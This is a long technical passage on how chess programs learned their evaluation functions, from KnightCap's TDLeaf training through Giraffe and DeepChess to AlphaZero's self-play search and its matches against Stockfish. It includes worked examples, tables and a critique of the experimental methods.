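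To avoid learning from opponents' blunders, Baxter and colleagues ignored any rise in the score unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. If the opponent played the expected move and the score went up, the earlier score had probably been too low. They kept every fall in the score, because a fall could be treated as KnightCap's own mistake. In a later version they ignored a rise after an unpredicted move only if the opponent also had a lower rating than KnightCap, since predicting a stronger player's blunders is a useful skill. They couldn't tell whether the change made any difference.

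The rule also throws away useful corrections, because the score can rise after an unexpected but good move. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, by Joel Veness, David Silver and two colleagues, later traced the problem to TDLeaf's target, which is a score from after the opponent's actual reply. The paper points out that such a target is accurate only if both players are already strong.

### Online play and self-play

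To see how much the opponents mattered, Baxter and colleagues started again from the piece values and trained KnightCap on 600 games against itself, twice as many as it had played online. They then fixed the weights of both versions and played them against each other for 100 games. The self-taught version scored 11 points, which puts it about 360 rating points behind.

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver thought KnightCap learned less well from self-play because chess has no dice, which made its games against itself much alike. Those games also looked very different from games between people of the same strength. Online opponents kept steering KnightCap into positions that it scored too highly and that they could force again. Such mistakes lose games, and self-play does not readily expose them. The opponents also got stronger as KnightCap did, because most players on the server preferred to play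 someone near their own rating.

Smith objected that the test was unfair to self-play, because a program can easily vary its games by choosing at random among moves of equal value. Smith's own program, which did this, started with every piece worth the same and learned from 10,000 games against itself, searching four plies. Its learned piece values scored 58 to 59 percent against the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. Don Dailey of MIT used the same method on Cilkchess, a program of grandmaster strength, to learn more than 200 positional weights as well as the piece values. The learned weights scored about 61 percent against carefully hand-tuned ones.

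So self-play could work, but variety was not always enough. Veness and colleagues started with random weights for 1,812 features and used a small opening book to vary the games. On a scale where the untrained program stood at 250, TDLeaf reached only 1068. Their own method, TreeStrap, reached 2157. (These ratings apply only within their tournament and say nothing about strength against people.)

TreeStrap trains on every position in the search tree, moving its score towards the value the same search computed for it. It doesn't need an opponent's actual reply, so a weak opponent does less harm to the training. It also trains the evaluator on the strange positions that come up in a search, such as those after a player gives away a queen for nothing. Sensible players hardly ever reach these positions, and TDLeaf rarely trains on them because it follows only the best line. But if the evaluator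 misjudges one, the wrong score may pass all the way up the tree and change the move.

NeuroChess had much the same trouble with central queens in grandmaster games. But even TreeStrap learned better weights from games against Shredder, a commercial engine of grandmaster strength, than from self-play. The weights from the Shredder games rated about 150 points higher online.

### Why KnightCap did not use a neural network

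Baxter and colleagues used a weighted sum because they believed that chess tactics required a deep search and that a neural network was too slow for that. They were still willing to give up some speed for better judgement, and KnightCap's evaluator took considerable computation.

For each square, KnightCap recorded which of the 32 pieces attacked it and used this to work out who controlled the square. That calculation took about 30 percent of the program's time, but it let the evaluator recognise, without trying any moves, hanging pieces, trapped pieces and pieces that had to defend too many others. Baxter and colleagues noted that the more accurate scores also tended to shrink the search tree, which recovered some of the lost speed.

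Two features ran a tiny search of captures inside the evaluator, letting each piece move only once. It wasn't clear that they improved the scores much, but they did help the main search order its moves.

By then KnightCap had 1,468 features for each of four stages of the game, or 5,872 weights. It easily beat Crafty, the best public-domain program of the time, when Crafty was limited to KnightCap's search depth. But KnightCap ran about ten times slower than Crafty and routinely lost badly to faster programs that searched more deeply.

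If each ply takes six times as long to search as the last, a tenfold difference in speed amounts to about 1.3 plies. By Heinz's measurements of Fritz at five to ten plies, that is worth roughly 145 to 220 rating points. KnightCap's better evaluator would have had to add at least that much to make up for the lost speed. KnightCap won at equal depth and lost at equal time, as one would expect of an evaluator that judges positions well but too slowly, although its evaluator was not a neural network.

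Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluator could fix this, because it would have to "predict tactics statically", that is, from the board alone. The quiescence search handles captures that are already available, but a position with no captures can still be lost. Suppose KnightCap's search stops at seven plies in a quiet position, and on the eighth ply an enemy knight can jump to a square where it attacks the king and queen. A ten-ply search reaches the capture of the queen. KnightCap's evaluator would have to detect from the placement of the pieces that the knight can reach that square, that nothing can capture it there, and that the king has no reply that also saves the queen. A weight for each square or attacked piece can't express such a combination, but a search finds it by playing the moves. Baxter and colleagues saw more promise in a program that could learn which lines to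 search more deeply.

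## Giraffe and DeepChess, 2015 and 2016: deep networks inside a traditional search

Baxter and colleagues had ruled out neural networks for chess because they thought a network would be too slow. By 2015 that objection was weaker. Processors could do arithmetic on many numbers at once, and researchers had learned to train deep networks, which have several layers and can build complicated features out of simpler ones. Two programs, Giraffe in 2015 and DeepChess in 2016, put a deep network inside an alpha-beta search. Giraffe matched an established engine on a test of positional judgement but lost badly to it in games. DeepChess played about as well as a strong hand-tuned engine when both had equal time.

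### Giraffe's inputs

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, repeated the KnightCap experiment with a network that had to find its own features. The obvious way to describe the board to the network is a list of 768 yes-or-no inputs, one for each type and colour of piece on each square. Lai thought this was unlikely to work well. When a bishop moves, one input switches off and another switches on, whether it moves to a neighbouring square or to the far side of the board, although the longer move usually matters more.

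Giraffe's inputs give the coordinates of each piece instead, so moving a piece a short distance changes the inputs only slightly. They also include the least valuable attacker and defender of every piece and every square, and how far each bishop, rook and queen can move in each direction. The side to move, castling rights and piece counts bring the total to 363 inputs.

Lai compared ways of describing the board by training a network on each one to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of five million positions. The description Lai chose contains no evaluation terms but does include chess knowledge. For example, if the inputs show that a queen's least valuable attacker is a pawn, the network does not have to work out how pawns capture.

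### A random move before training

To train Giraffe, Lai drew five million positions at random from a database of computer games. Lai wanted positions that resembled real games but included lopsided ones, because a search reaches those constantly. So Giraffe made one random legal move in each position before training on it. With about 35 legal moves per position, this gave some 175 million possible starting positions. In many of them, a piece has just moved to a square where the opponent can take it for nothing. The grandmaster games that led to NeuroChess's central-queen error contained hardly any such positions.

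Giraffe played 12 moves against itself from each starting position and adjusted its weights by TDLeaf, so it did not need the results of the database games. Its network had first been trained for a few seconds to count material, much as KnightCap had begun with sensible piece values. The full training took about 72 hours on a 20-core machine.

### A positional test and real games

Lai tested the evaluator on the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions on 15 themes such as open files and control of the centre. The best move in each position earns ten points and some others earn fewer, for a maximum of 15,000. Giraffe scored about 6,000 with only material knowledge and about 9,500 after training. In the computer chess forum post *New Giraffe (Sept 8)*, Lai reported that this was about Crafty's score, and that Giraffe had searched less than a tenth as many nodes.

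That is good evidence of positional judgement. It is little evidence about tactics, since the suite deliberately avoids positions with deep tactical lines.

Lai estimated that Giraffe played at about the level of an International Master, among the top 2.2 percent of rated tournament players. With a basic weighted-sum evaluator, the same program had played slightly below Candidate Master, a title that requires a rating about 200 points lower. The learned parts therefore made the program stronger despite their slowness, though the evaluator they replaced was a simple one. On a rating list for computer engines, Giraffe was rated 2382, plus or minus 42 points, after 189 games. The best engines of the time were rated many hundreds of points higher.

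Another forum member posted the result of a match between Giraffe and a development version of Crafty in Lai's thread. Crafty scored 89 percent over 200 games, a lead of about 360 rating points. Giraffe had equalled Crafty's positional score, so its heavy loss suggests that the difference lay in search and tactics. Giraffe searched only roughly 200,000 nodes per second on that member's computer. It also lacked the aggressive pruning that other engines used, because Lai preferred to let learned systems make such decisions.

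Some forum members doubted that any slow evaluator was worth having. When one argued that searching deeper had always beaten evaluating better, matthewlai replied in *Giraffe, new release (Aug 17)* that Giraffe searched at a fifth of Fairy-Max's speed and beat it by 200 points. This was a fair counterexample, but Fairy-Max is a small engine with a simple evaluation, so the result did not show that Giraffe could compete with the leading engines.

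### A second network to guide the search

Giraffe could learn which lines to search more deeply, as Baxter and colleagues had hoped a program would. Each position in its search tree has a probability of arising if both sides play the best moves. The search divides that probability among the legal moves and stops following a line when its probability falls below a threshold, rather than at a fixed depth. Even when the probability was divided equally, this method beat a fixed-depth search by about 26 points in a basic implementation, because it spends less effort on positions with many possible moves.

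Lai then trained a second network to divide the probability unequally. The training data were five million positions from inside search trees, where the network would be used, each paired with the best move that Giraffe's own search had found. The network's first choice was the best move in 46 percent of test positions, and in 28 percent when Lai excluded positions where the best move was a winning capture.

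With its running time left out of the account, this network was worth 48 points. But near the ends of lines it took longer to rank the moves than to search them, so Lai used it only at positions with more than about 100 nodes below them. The gain then fell to about 20 points. (The margin of error on both figures is 12.)

Lai gave up Giraffe on joining Google DeepMind in 2016 and was soon working on AlphaZero, according to *Matthew Lai*, a page at ChessProgramming.org.

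### Tesauro's comparison training

The DeepChess network takes two positions and predicts which is better for White, without giving either one a score.

The idea goes back to Tesauro's backgammon work in the late 1980s, before TD-Gammon. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro argued that experts do not think in absolute scores, so asking them to score thousands of moves would be slow and unnatural. It is easier to record which move an expert chose and train the network to prefer the resulting position to each alternative. Tesauro trained a network this way on 400 games in which he played both sides. In the largest and hardest category of positions, it picked his move 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for an earlier network that scored moves one by one. The new network had about 300 weights, and the earlier one had 8,000.

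A network that only compares positions can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends only on those two numbers, which always have a consistent order.

### How DeepChess learned to compare

*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2017), which won the best paper award at a neural network conference in 2016, used 640,000 games from a database of matches between chess engines. The researchers dropped the draws, which they found did not help, and kept the 386,082 games that one side won. They took ten random positions from each game, excluding the first five moves and any position where the next move was a capture, because a capture usually wins material only until the opponent recaptures.

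Each training pair consisted of one position from a game White won and one from a game White lost, in random order, and the network had to pick the position from the game White won. The network received each position as the 768 yes-or-no inputs that Lai had rejected, plus five for castling rights and the side to move.

David and colleagues first trained the lower layers without using game results. These layers learned to compress a position into 100 numbers, from which a matching network could rebuild it. Two copies of these layers, one for each position, then fed joint layers that compared the two positions. The whole network had nearly a million weights, about 15 times as many as the networks that did worst in Mannen and Wiering's tournament. Those networks had also received the square of every piece, so Mannen and Wiering were probably right that the networks needed more training games.

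The finished network picked the right position in 98.0 percent of held-out pairs, which probably overstates how well it judged positions from new games. David and colleagues held out 200,000 positions but do not say that they held out whole games. If they chose the positions at random, nearly every one had eight or nine others from the same game in the training set, with the same result and often a similar pawn structure. The network could then score well partly by recognising the game.

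A small calculation points the same way. Suppose a share q of the positions on each side are toss-ups and the winner is obvious from the board in all the others. A perfect judge then goes wrong only when both positions in a pair are toss-ups, and then half the time, so its accuracy is

1 − q²/2

A score of 98 percent would require the eventual winner to be plain in four out of five positions from move six onwards, which seems too many for games between engines. The matches are better evidence because the network had to choose moves in new games.

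### Alpha-beta without scores

DeepChess uses two positions as its alpha-beta bounds instead of the usual two scores. In Shannon's small tree, White's first move leads to a position worth +1 after Black's best reply. DeepChess would store that position. When it tries White's second move and reaches a reply by Black, it uses the network to compare the new position with the stored one. If the stored one is better for White, DeepChess skips Black's other replies.

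Skipping those replies is safe only if the comparisons have a consistent order, so that anything worse for White than the new position is also worse than the remembered one. Unlike Tesauro's network, DeepChess mixes the two positions in its joint layers, so nothing prevents it from preferring position A to B, B to C, and C to A. The search could then cut off the wrong branch, and its choice could depend on the order in which it tried the moves. David and colleagues report no check for this.

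The training pairs also differ from Tesauro's. His network compared positions one move apart, from the same turn of the same game, while DeepChess learned from positions in unrelated games. This matters because, during a search, DeepChess mostly compares positions that differ by a few moves.

The full network was far too slow for a chess engine. David and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller one, with about an eighth as many weights, to copy its outputs, a technique called distillation. The small network kept 97.1 percent accuracy. They saved more time by storing the result of the lower layers for each position, so that a position needed this work only once however many comparisons it took part in. And since a board has at most 32 pieces, fewer than 5 percent of the inputs are ever switched on, which makes the large first layer cheap. (Stockfish's later network takes this further by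 updating that layer after each move instead of recomputing it.)

### Matches against Falcon and Crafty

David and colleagues put the network into Falcon, a grandmaster-level engine that had come second in a world championship for speed chess in 2008. Falcon's own evaluator had more than 100 parameters and nearly ten years of tuning behind it. DeepChess was the same program with this evaluator removed, so the match against the original Falcon measures the evaluation gap directly. It played 100 games in each match. The ranges are the widest that 100 games allow, on the assumption that there were no draws:

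| Opponent | Time for DeepChess | Time for opponent | Score | Elo difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 51.5–48.5 | +10 | −60 to +80 |
| Crafty | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 59–41 | +63 | −5 to +135 |
| Falcon | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 63.5–36.5 | +96 | +30 to +170 |

At equal time, DeepChess and Falcon performed about equally, with a wide margin of error. Stockfish's developers write in their FAQ that accurately measuring the difference between top engines usually takes tens of thousands of games. DeepChess's win over Crafty is less informative about evaluation because Crafty used a different search.

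In the two-hour match, DeepChess had four times as long as Falcon, to make up for an evaluator that David and colleagues had measured as four times slower. They concluded that DeepChess's evaluation was considerably better. They are probably right, but the match may overstate the difference. If Falcon spent only half its time on evaluation and the rest on generating moves and other work, the slower evaluator would make the whole program 2.5 times slower, and four times the clock would let DeepChess search 1.6 times as many nodes as Falcon. A match at equal nodes would have avoided this problem.

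### How much better a slower evaluator has to be

Suppose a new evaluator makes the whole program n times slower, and each extra ply multiplies the work by b. In the same time, the search loses

log n / log b

plies. With b at about six, the best case for plain alpha-beta, a program four times slower loses 0.8 of a ply.

Modern engines have a much lower b because they skip or shorten so many lines. According to the Stockfish project's *Useful data*, Stockfish 10, which still had a hand-written evaluator, searched 4.2 million nodes to reach depth 20 from the starting position and 135 million to reach depth 30. That is about 1.4 times as many nodes for each extra ply, so an engine slowed fourfold loses four plies of nominal depth. Each of those plies is also worth less, so the number of plies lost doesn't show how much the slowdown reduces playing strength.

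Measuring time directly works better. In games of about a minute per side, giving Stockfish eight times as long was worth 218 points, or 73 for each doubling. A program n times slower therefore has to gain about 73 × log₂(n) points from its better judgement just to break even:

| Slowdown | Plies lost, b = 5.9 | Plies lost, b = 1.4 | Elo needed | Score needed at equal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
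| 2 times | 0.4 | 2 | 73 | 60% |
| 4 times | 0.8 | 4 | 145 | 70% |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 7 | 240 | 80% |
| 100 times | 2.6 | 13 | 480 | 94% |

In one experiment that checks the rule, the project's developers switched off a shortcut in Stockfish's later neural network, which left every evaluation the same but cut the speed by 46 percent. The rule predicts a loss of 65 points, and the measured loss was 68.

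The rate is not constant, though, because doubling the time helps more in very fast games than in slow ones, and the last row of the table applies the rate far beyond what the project measured. In DeepChess's half-hour games, four times as much time raised its result against Falcon by 86 points, or roughly 43 per doubling, though there were too few games for a precise figure. At that rate, a program four times slower needs to score about 62 percent at equal nodes to break even at equal time. DeepChess scored 63.5 percent with the extra time and was about level without it, which is consistent with the rule.

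Giraffe searched a tenth as many nodes as Crafty, which would account for about 240 of the 360 points it was behind. The rest could come from its plainer search or from weaker tactical judgement. To make up for being 100 times slower, an evaluator would have needed to score around 94 percent against GNU Chess at equal depth, and NeuroChess won 25 percent of its last 400 games. Faster hardware would have narrowed its deficit but not removed it, because its judgement was also worse.

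### Game results as noisy labels

DeepChess learned only from who won, and a final result is a noisy label for an early position. Lai avoided such labels in Giraffe because a player can lose an otherwise perfect game through one blunder, and every position in the game then counts as lost, including those that came from good moves. For example, if Black blunders on move 35 of a level game and loses, the positions from moves 10, 20 and 30 are all labelled as wins for White. Giraffe instead used temporal-difference learning, which puts most of the correction near move 35, where the score jumped.

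David and colleagues reduced this noise by leaving out the first five moves, which predict the result least well, and positions just before a capture. The second exclusion removes many positions in which the material count is about to change, but it depends only on the move actually played. If Black has just taken White's queen and White gives a check before taking back, the position before the check stays in the data with White a queen down. Neither exclusion removes the noise from a blunder later in the game, such as on move 35.

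Having many games does help. If White and Black blunder equally often, level positions lead to as many wins as losses, and the network learns that they are level. Pairing the positions adds less than it seems to. David and colleagues pointed out that their data allowed 6.5 trillion different pairs, and took this as a guarantee against overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones. But all those pairs come from the same 386,082 game results, each shared by ten positions, and training used each position several hundred times.

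DeepChess often preferred positions in which it was a pawn or two down but had attacking chances. David and colleagues likened this to the style of human grandmasters, but it may come from a bias in the training games, which adding more games would not remove. An engine usually gives up a pawn because its search has found something in return, so a side that is a pawn down in the database has compensation more often than a side that is a pawn down in a position reached during a search. The same kind of bias led NeuroChess to overrate central queens. Dropping the draws, about 40 percent of the games, may have added another bias, since an extra pawn that usually leads to a draw then appears only in games that somebody won.

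Even so, DeepChess learned only from game records and matched a well-tuned evaluator at equal time. Its network was far larger than NeuroChess's evaluator and learned from about 160 times as many games. Misleading records can't fully explain why the earlier networks failed, because a network trained on enough records could overcome much of the damage.

Better labels still helped. When David and colleagues trained a small network directly on the game results, it reached 95.4 percent accuracy. A network of the same size, trained on the same positions to copy the large network's outputs, reached 97.1 percent. A crushing position and a slightly better one get the same label if both games were won, but the large network can give them different probabilities. Some of the improvement may have come from copying what the large network had learned about particular games.

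## AlphaZero, 2017: a network trained by its own search

Earlier chess programs that learned used alpha-beta search and had help from people or other programs, such as hand-made features, sensible starting values for the pieces, or records of other players' games. AlphaZero started with random weights and only the rules, and learned by playing itself with a different kind of search. After nine hours of training, it beat Stockfish, then still a traditional engine and the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), by 64 points to 36.

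### One network and a different search

AlphaZero's single network produces both a policy and a value between −1 and +1. Its inputs are the locations of the pieces now and at each of the previous seven plies, along with castling rights, repetitions and move counts. They include no piece values, attack maps or pawn-structure terms. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the network's size as 27.6 million weights, nearly 30 times as many as DeepChess has.

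Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one position at a time. Each round, called a simulation, has three steps:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the moves with the highest selection scores until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It runs the network once on that position, which gives a value and a probability for each move from there. If the game is over, it uses the actual result instead.
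3. It adds the value to the running average of every move on the path, changing the sign at each ply because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

A move's value is therefore an average over all the positions the search has reached through it, whereas alpha-beta would use only the position at the end of the best line. As the search goes on, it increasingly returns to the best moves and replies, so the average moves towards the value of the best line.

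In tactical positions this drift can be too slow. Suppose White's queen captures a defended pawn and Black has 35 replies. The network scores White at +0.3 after 34 of them and at −0.9 after the recapture. After the search has tried each reply once, the average is still +0.27 and the blunder looks good, while minimax would score it at −0.9.

Earlier versions of the search usually had no network and scored positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. As *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman argued in 2010 that such a search tends to misjudge "shallow traps", positions that the opponent can win with a short forced sequence. The same researchers reported in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that adding an evaluator helped a good deal. But chess programs using this kind of search remained much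 weaker than alpha-beta programs until AlphaZero. Its policy reduces the problem of shallow traps by giving the recapture a high probability, so the search tries it early.

DeepMind argued that averaging has an advantage too, because it tends to cancel the strange errors a large network sometimes makes, while alpha-beta passes the biggest ones up the tree. Suppose 35 positions are exactly level, and the network's scores for them are off by about 0.1 at random. The highest score will be about +0.2, and the average will typically be within 0.02 of zero. The argument is plausible, but averaging can't be essential, because Stockfish later did well with a network inside alpha-beta.

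### Which move to try next

At each position in the tree, AlphaZero tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far for the side to move. P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. The second term is large for a move that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move.

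C sets the weight of the second term. The forum thread *Alphazero news* reproduces DeepMind's published code, in which C is 1.25 + ln((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652). C is 1.25 at the start, 1.29 after 800 simulations and about 3.1 after 100,000, so long searches put more weight on rarely explored moves.

Suppose White has three moves. The policy assigns 0.6 to capturing a defended pawn with the queen, 0.3 to a knight move and 0.1 to a pawn move. The network's value right after the capture is +0.3, but any simulation that reaches Black's recapture returns −0.9. The knight move always returns +0.1 and the pawn move 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, C stays at 1.25, an untried move has a Q of 0, and N counts as 1 in the first simulation.

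| Simulation | Score, queen takes pawn | Score, knight move | Score, pawn move | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.125 | Queen | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.125 | Queen | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.530 | 0.177 | Knight | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.425 | 0.217 | Knight | +0.1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.250 | Knight | +0.1 |
| 6 | 0.259 | 0.310 | 0.280 | Knight | +0.1 |
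| 7 | 0.312 | 0.284 | 0.306 | Queen | −0.9 |
| 8 | −0.004 | 0.298 | 0.331 | Pawn | 0 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 0.312 | 0.177 | Knight | +0.1 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.188 | Knight | +0.1 |

In the first simulation the capture scores 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, easily the highest. In the second it scores 0.3 + 0.75/2 = 0.675, still the highest, but the search follows Black's best reply and finds the recapture, which returns −0.9. The capture's average drops to −0.3, and the search turns to the knight move. In simulation 7 it returns to the capture, because the second term has grown while the move went unvisited, and gets another −0.9.

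After ten simulations, the search has tried the capture three times, the knight move six times and the pawn move once. Their shares of the visits are 30, 60 and 10 percent, compared with the 60, 30 and 10 percent the policy gave them. With the same values, the capture would have about 3 percent of the visits after 800 simulations.

### Training on the search's results

AlphaZero trains on its own games. For each position it stores the shares of visits from the search, called π, and after the game it adds the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity smaller:

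(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value v towards the result of the game, the second pulls the policy p towards the visit shares, and the last discourages very large weights. In the worked example, the second term starts at 1.106 and would fall to its minimum of 0.898 if the policy learned to give the three moves probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 percent.

With that improved policy, the network starts its next search with the knight move. It doesn't have to rediscover the recapture, so it can use those simulations to examine what comes later. The new visit shares give the policy something more to learn, and the cycle repeats.

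Training starts slowly because a random network's values are meaningless. The only reliable information comes from finished games and from simulations that happen to reach checkmate. The network can first learn to judge positions near the end of the game, which helps it judge slightly earlier ones, much as in temporal-difference learning. However, the value target is the result of the game, so it is as noisy as the labels DeepChess learned from.

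DeepMind made up for the noise with a huge number of games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself, running 800 simulations per move in about 40 milliseconds. That is over 100 times as many games as DeepChess learned from and about 18,000 times as many as NeuroChess had. DeepMind generated them in nine hours on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. A single chip would have needed about five years. In the 1990s, Thrun had hoped that special chips would solve the speed problem, and they did, at least for training.

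The same method also worked for shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

### Tactics and refutations in the training data

Thrun's fork example showed how slowly a program learns tactics from results alone. AlphaZero's search finds the fork by playing it out. For that position, the visit shares then show that the move allowing the fork is bad and which move is better. Each position supplies a training target for every legal move, as well as the game's result.

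KnightCap also used its search to improve its training, but its training method, TDLeaf, trained the evaluator to score calm positions and relied on the search to resolve quick tactics. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to learn about captures in progress, which it can do from the visit shares.

Self-play also produces the refutations that expert games leave out. NeuroChess overrated central queens because grandmasters put a queen in the centre only when it is safe there. If AlphaZero's network has the same bias, AlphaZero brings its queen out too early in self-play, and its opponent, the same network with the same search, attacks it. The resulting losses become training data. Thrun saw self-play remove this error, but could not run enough of it.

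For this to work, the program has to play bad moves sometimes. During self-play, AlphaZero mixes random noise, with a weight of 25 percent, into the policy for the position on the board. It also chooses its early moves at random in proportion to their visits, so after 800 simulations it would play the queen's capture in the worked example about three times in a hundred. The noise and the random choices provide some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon.

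*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a failure that shows how much the loop depends on good search. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style program and tried to save time by searching less in positions where a deeper search seemed unlikely to change the policy much. More than a third of positions got, on average, about 36 percent of the usual simulations. The resulting programs rated 60 to 100 points lower than comparable ones trained with equal search in every position. One explanation Braun gives is that a shallow search mostly repeats the network's own preferences, which teaches it little.

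In an earlier version, Braun left the late stages of long games out of the training data and searched them less. The program then often failed to win winning endgames. Between 27 and 32 percent of games ran into the length limit, and the unreliable results assigned to those games also made the labels of their earlier positions unreliable. The problem went away after Braun restored the endgames and changed several other things, so restoring the endgames may not fully explain the improvement.

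The search can correct only the mistakes it has time to find. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go that learned ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, slowly and never fully mastered them. Leela had a similar problem in chess with Plaskett's Puzzle. Maharaj and colleagues attributed its failure partly to a sacrifice in the solution, which the search could rate as good only after it had found the whole mating sequence.

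### The matches against Stockfish

In the 2017 match, each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero, running on a single machine with four TPUs, beat Stockfish 8 in 28 games, 25 of them as White, and drew 72. The score corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, with a 95 percent range of roughly 70 to 135. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, or about 875 times as many.

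Many chess players thought the conditions unfair. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, sent Chess.com a list of objections, which Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish is designed to spend more time on positions that need it, and a fixed minute per move prevented this. The version used was a year old and ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Its table of positions already searched was also far too small. At 70 million positions per second, Stockfish visited 4.2 billion positions in a minute, about four for every byte of the one-gigabyte table. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

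The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) included a similar complaint about the clock, since nearly all competitions give each side a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, comparing the match to a Google supercomputer playing against a laptop. His comparison confuses training with play, because AlphaZero used thousands of chips to learn but only four in the match. Still, there was no obvious way to compare four TPUs with Stockfish's ordinary processors.

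In December 2018, DeepMind published a longer test in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. The test used the same processor setup and kind of time control as engine tournaments. Stockfish had a 32-gigabyte hash table, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
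| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero, positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish, positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

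Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, and the 95 percent range for that lead over 1,000 games was only about 44 to 60 points. The better conditions probably account for much of the drop. AlphaZero still won clearly, so the 2017 conditions had exaggerated its lead but were not the only reason for it.

Further matches addressed other objections. AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, by nearly the same margin according to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. It also beat a version with a strong opening book, and won from the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it searched about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched. McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish came out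 ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth of Stockfish's time.

The hardware question remained open because AlphaZero was built for TPUs, which Stockfish could not use. Silver and colleagues likened the speed of one first-generation TPU to that of a high-end graphics card, so AlphaZero's four TPUs were powerful but not out of reach for an outside laboratory.

The matches also don't measure the evaluation gap directly, since the two programs differed in their evaluators, searches and chips. But they do show that a program with a slow neural network could beat the best traditional engine at equal time. Silver and colleagues tentatively suggested that AlphaZero makes up for its low speed by concentrating on the most promising lines. Its judgement seems to have helped as well. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who said that traditional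 engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift in positions with no concrete solution to calculate, and that AlphaZero was at its best in such positions.

### What search added at play time

DeepMind's matches tested only the complete program. Ruoss and colleagues later ran AlphaZero's network with and without search in a tournament. They had set up the tournament to test a large network trained using Stockfish to play without search. They also tested both versions of AlphaZero on 10,000 tactical puzzles from the website Lichess, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

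| AlphaZero version | Network evaluations per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Value alone | about 30 | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Both, with 400 simulations | up to 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |

The version with search was rated 693 points above the policy network and 478 above the value network. It would therefore score about 98 percent against the policy network and 94 percent against the value network.

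The value network beat the policy by 215 points, probably because it scores the position after each move, while the policy judges every move from the current position. Neither examines the opponent's reply. The value network still solved 82 percent of the puzzles, which an evaluator like Shannon's could hardly do, so it must have learned to recognise many threats from the board.

The policy failed 44 percent of the puzzles and the value network 18 percent, but with search the failure rate fell below 5 percent. AlphaZero's network learned from searches in 44 million games, yet a few hundred simulations during play still made it far stronger. This supports the explanation that the network is weaker without search because it lacks tactical depth.

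### Search and network size in a 2026 self-play program

In 2017 Romstad found it "a little disheartening" that programs like AlphaZero needed massive hardware, and predicted that hobbyists would be unable to afford to create them. Nine years later Braun trained one in two and a half days on a rented computer with eight consumer graphics cards. The final run cost $43.20, not counting earlier experiments. The network has 6.32 million weights, less than a quarter as many as AlphaZero's, and learned from 3.25 million games.

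Braun tested it against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of positions per move. Each match lasted 100 games, and the ratings come from a published estimate of Stockfish's strength at each of those limits:

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
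| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search added 1,593 points in all, half of them from the first 100 simulations. Each doubling added about 140 points between 100 and 1,000 simulations, but about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000. Heinz saw a similar decline in gains when Fritz searched deeper, though over a much smaller range.

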